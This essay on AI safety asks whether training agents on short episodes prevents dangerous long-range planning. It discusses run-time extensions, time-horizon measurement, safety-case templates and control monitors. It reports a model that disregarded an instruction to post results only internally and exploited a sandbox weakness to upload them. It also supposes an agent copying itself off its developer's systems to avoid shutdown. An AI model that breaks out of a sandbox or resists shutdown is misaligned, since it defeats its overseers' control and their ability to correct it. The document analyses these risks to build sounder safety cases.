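Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, discussed whether skill carries over to longer spans in the comments on Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo expects developers to train systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks with slow feedback. Christiano suggests several ways in which a system that plans well over 100 days might also do so over 10,000:

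- It could apply a short-range predictor over and over, as MuZero does with its world model.
- It could work out by deduction, from general facts about the world, which actions are good over the longer period.
- It could have learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and hours into days, and go on to group weeks into months in the same way.
- It could gather money and other flexible resources now, and make its next 99-day plan tomorrow.

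He then gives a reason to expect training to favour such methods. Many ways of reasoning work at the length used in training, but some fail on longer tasks. Suppose a developer trains a system on tasks that take three seconds, then 30 seconds, then five minutes. Each increase eliminates ways of reasoning that worked only at the previous length. Those that still work after several increases are more likely to work after the next.

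If Christiano is right, longer episodes weaken the safety argument in two ways. They give the agent direct practice over a longer span, and they make its reasoning more likely to work beyond that span. A developer who has lengthened episodes from minutes to hours has already partly selected for such reasoning.

The selection works only if longer tasks pose the same kinds of problem as shorter ones. Lengthening tasks from three seconds to five minutes would eliminate an agent that loses track of what it is doing, but not one that handles suppliers badly, because no supplier gives up on a customer within five minutes. Christiano himself calls it a wide-open empirical question whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes will also do so over 1,000. The experiments with longer runs have had mixed results.

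Christiano also mentions bootstrapping, which in the corridor example extended value estimates past the end of every training run. Where bootstrapping works, the claim that skill requires feedback over the whole span is false.

### What more run time adds

MuZero played Go better with much longer searches than it had in training, so computation at run time can extend planning in at least some cases.

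MuZero never had to plan past the length of a training episode, and longer searches added little on Atari, so the games don't show that an agent trained on hour-long tasks can plan over three months. But they do show that a developer can't rule this out just by pointing out that the network stays the same.

With a separate planning program, the planning span may be a single setting that any operator can raise. Raising it from an hour to a year will produce year-long plans, but they may be bad if the world model isn't accurate over that span.

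Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect little from learning on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens of text a year, while an AI system might train on a trillion. The worker would need about 500,000 years to read that much. (The essay says five million years, but its figures imply 500,000.) They therefore expect training to determine many of a system's fundamental abilities.

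This is a good reason to doubt that an agent will pick up a new skill mid-project. But an agent may not need a new skill to plan further ahead. If it learns that permits in a certain city take nine weeks and records this in its notes, that one line can change the order of all its work for the next two months. The number of tokens in such a note is a poor measure of its value.

Whether extra run time helps can depend on details outside the network. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the requested length of the summaries didn't match the space available for them, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents had to continue with only a short fragment of their history, so they repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Correcting the mismatch would have changed how well the agents could work over a long span without changing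 the network's parameters.

For language-model agents, the premise that nothing at run time extends planning is the weakest of the three. Summaries, notes and search can all extend the useful length of a run, though none does so reliably.

### Whether a dangerous plan has to be long

The conclusion relies on the assumption that dangerous plans take a long time, which is not in any of the premises. But an agent that wanted to avoid being shut down could try to copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control, and this might take only minutes if the agent were skilled enough at hacking.

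OpenAI gives an example on a smaller scale. It asked its long-running model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one worked for an hour until it found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its results. An agent unable to plan more than an hour ahead could also have escaped the sandbox this way.

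A long campaign doesn't necessarily need a long plan either. An agent that gained a little money and access every day could become powerful in a year without ever planning more than a day ahead. It would need goals that gave it a reason to keep gathering resources, but it wouldn't need the long-range planning ability that training on short episodes is supposed to keep it from learning.

Critics object more generally that duration is a poor guide to difficulty. Some things are easier to achieve in a month than in an hour, because an agent with more time can hire people, try several approaches and recover from mistakes. We therefore can't assume that an agent's success rate falls steadily as the time available grows.

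The reply is that long plans run into more events that are rare and severe. Recessions and sudden changes in the law seldom happen during an hour-long episode, so an agent gets almost no practice at dealing with them. But a language model has been trained on accounts of far more recessions than any manager has lived through. These accounts probably help less against an intelligent opponent, who can look for a move that nobody has written about. Duration therefore remains something for developers to pay attention to, and some of its defenders claim no more than that.

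Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy have a similar status. If the world is too unpredictable for brilliant year-long plans, an agent's plans might be no better than a competent person's. But a competent person can do a lot of harm, and a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent. One reader of their essay also pointed out that an AI system would need only one long-range strategy that worked, so an argument about strategies in general can't settle the matter.

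Measuring the length of tasks that agents can complete would avoid much of this debate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. For example, a model with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

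A time horizon far beyond the longest training episode would count directly against the short-episode argument, but a short one wouldn't establish it. The measure counts only working time, so ten minutes of paperwork followed by a nine-week wait for a visa counts as ten minutes. The tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success, unlike a project that depends on other people. The 50% success threshold is also arbitrary, and a dangerous plan that works one time in twenty may be unacceptable.

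### What an inability case would have to show

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the system could do unacceptable harm, such as helping someone without technical training to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A system that can't manage these is unlikely to manage harder ones. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, here hacking puzzles, and compares the system's results with those of people at different skill levels. The developer must also list defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

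A developer who applied Goemans and colleagues' template to planning would start with the shortest and simplest plan that could do serious harm, and show that the system can't carry out even that. Supporters of the short-episode argument tend to start instead with plans that take years, because those look furthest out of reach.

The length of episodes can be part of such a case, but the developer has to count every other source of long-range ability as well:

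| Source of long-range ability | Why episode length misses it | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | It describes projects that lasted years | How well the model predicts consequences months away |
| Bootstrapped value estimates | They can reach past the end of every run | How the training program treats the end of a run |
| Judges who reward long-term prospects | An hour's work can earn reward for results expected next year | What the judges assess |
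| Simulated projects | Months can pass in an hour | The longest simulated period |
| Notes, summaries, search and tools | An operator can add them after training | Results with the best available versions |

The developer also has to deal with the run-time budget, perhaps by limiting it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cap tokens, turns and elapsed time. The cap would have to apply across restarts, because otherwise a user could get round it by chaining short runs together, with the agent saving its notes between them. No cap would hold for a model that anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a system offline, because people can copy it and pass it on.

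Without an enforceable limit, the developer has to test the system at budgets well above those expected in use and report the results as a curve. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on a desktop computer, shows why this is useful. Kimi-K2.6, a language model, completed 17.0% of the tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100. With a limit of 300 steps, it completed 13 more tasks, four of them after step 150 and none after step 200. A test that stopped at 25 steps would have missed half of the agent's successes. The whole curve supports the more useful claim that extra steps alone had nearly stopped helping this agent on these tasks.

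A flat curve is evidence only about the set-up that produced it. An agent's performance may level off because the agent stops before reaching its step limit, so the developer should report both the number of steps used and the number allowed. Performance may rise again when summaries are added, as it did for the mathematics model. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see diminishing returns, and ideally until no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. For long-range planning, this would mean plotting a separate curve for each promising set-up, including one with search and one after fine-tuning on long tasks.

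Some failures in these tests will have nothing to do with planning. If the summaries break down, as they did in *T1*, an agent will repeat itself and run out of time, and its score will suggest an inability to plan. Goemans and colleagues recommend an independent review of transcripts from individual runs, which would catch this.

Fine-tuning has its own weakness, because a developer may have records of only a few long projects to train on while someone else has thousands. Goemans and colleagues raise the same problem for cyberattacks, where a government might hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities that evaluators can't see. They suggest setting conservative thresholds. In a test of three-month planning, the developer could count getting through the first month as a warning, without waiting for the agent to finish a whole project.

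Conservative thresholds matter even more because long tests produce few results. Suppose a developer runs 30 three-month trials and the agent fails every one. An agent with a 1% chance of success in each trial would fail all 30 about 74% of the time. If 300 copies of that agent ran with independent chances of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Thirty failures therefore don't rule out a system that is dangerous when many copies run at once.

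The tests also have to match how people will use the system. OpenAI found that its existing evaluations had missed failures that appeared when staff used the long-running model. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and concluded that evaluations should reflect how long runs last in real use. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to commit in writing to revising the case when circumstances change. A longer run-time limit, a new memory tool or a longer training run would each be a reason to revise an argument based on short episodes.

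A developer that can't establish inability can make other arguments. Goemans and colleagues mention control, where safeguards prevent the system from doing harm, and trustworthiness, where the system could do harm but consistently behaves well. OpenAI relied on control when it restored limited access to its model. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run, rather than one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user.
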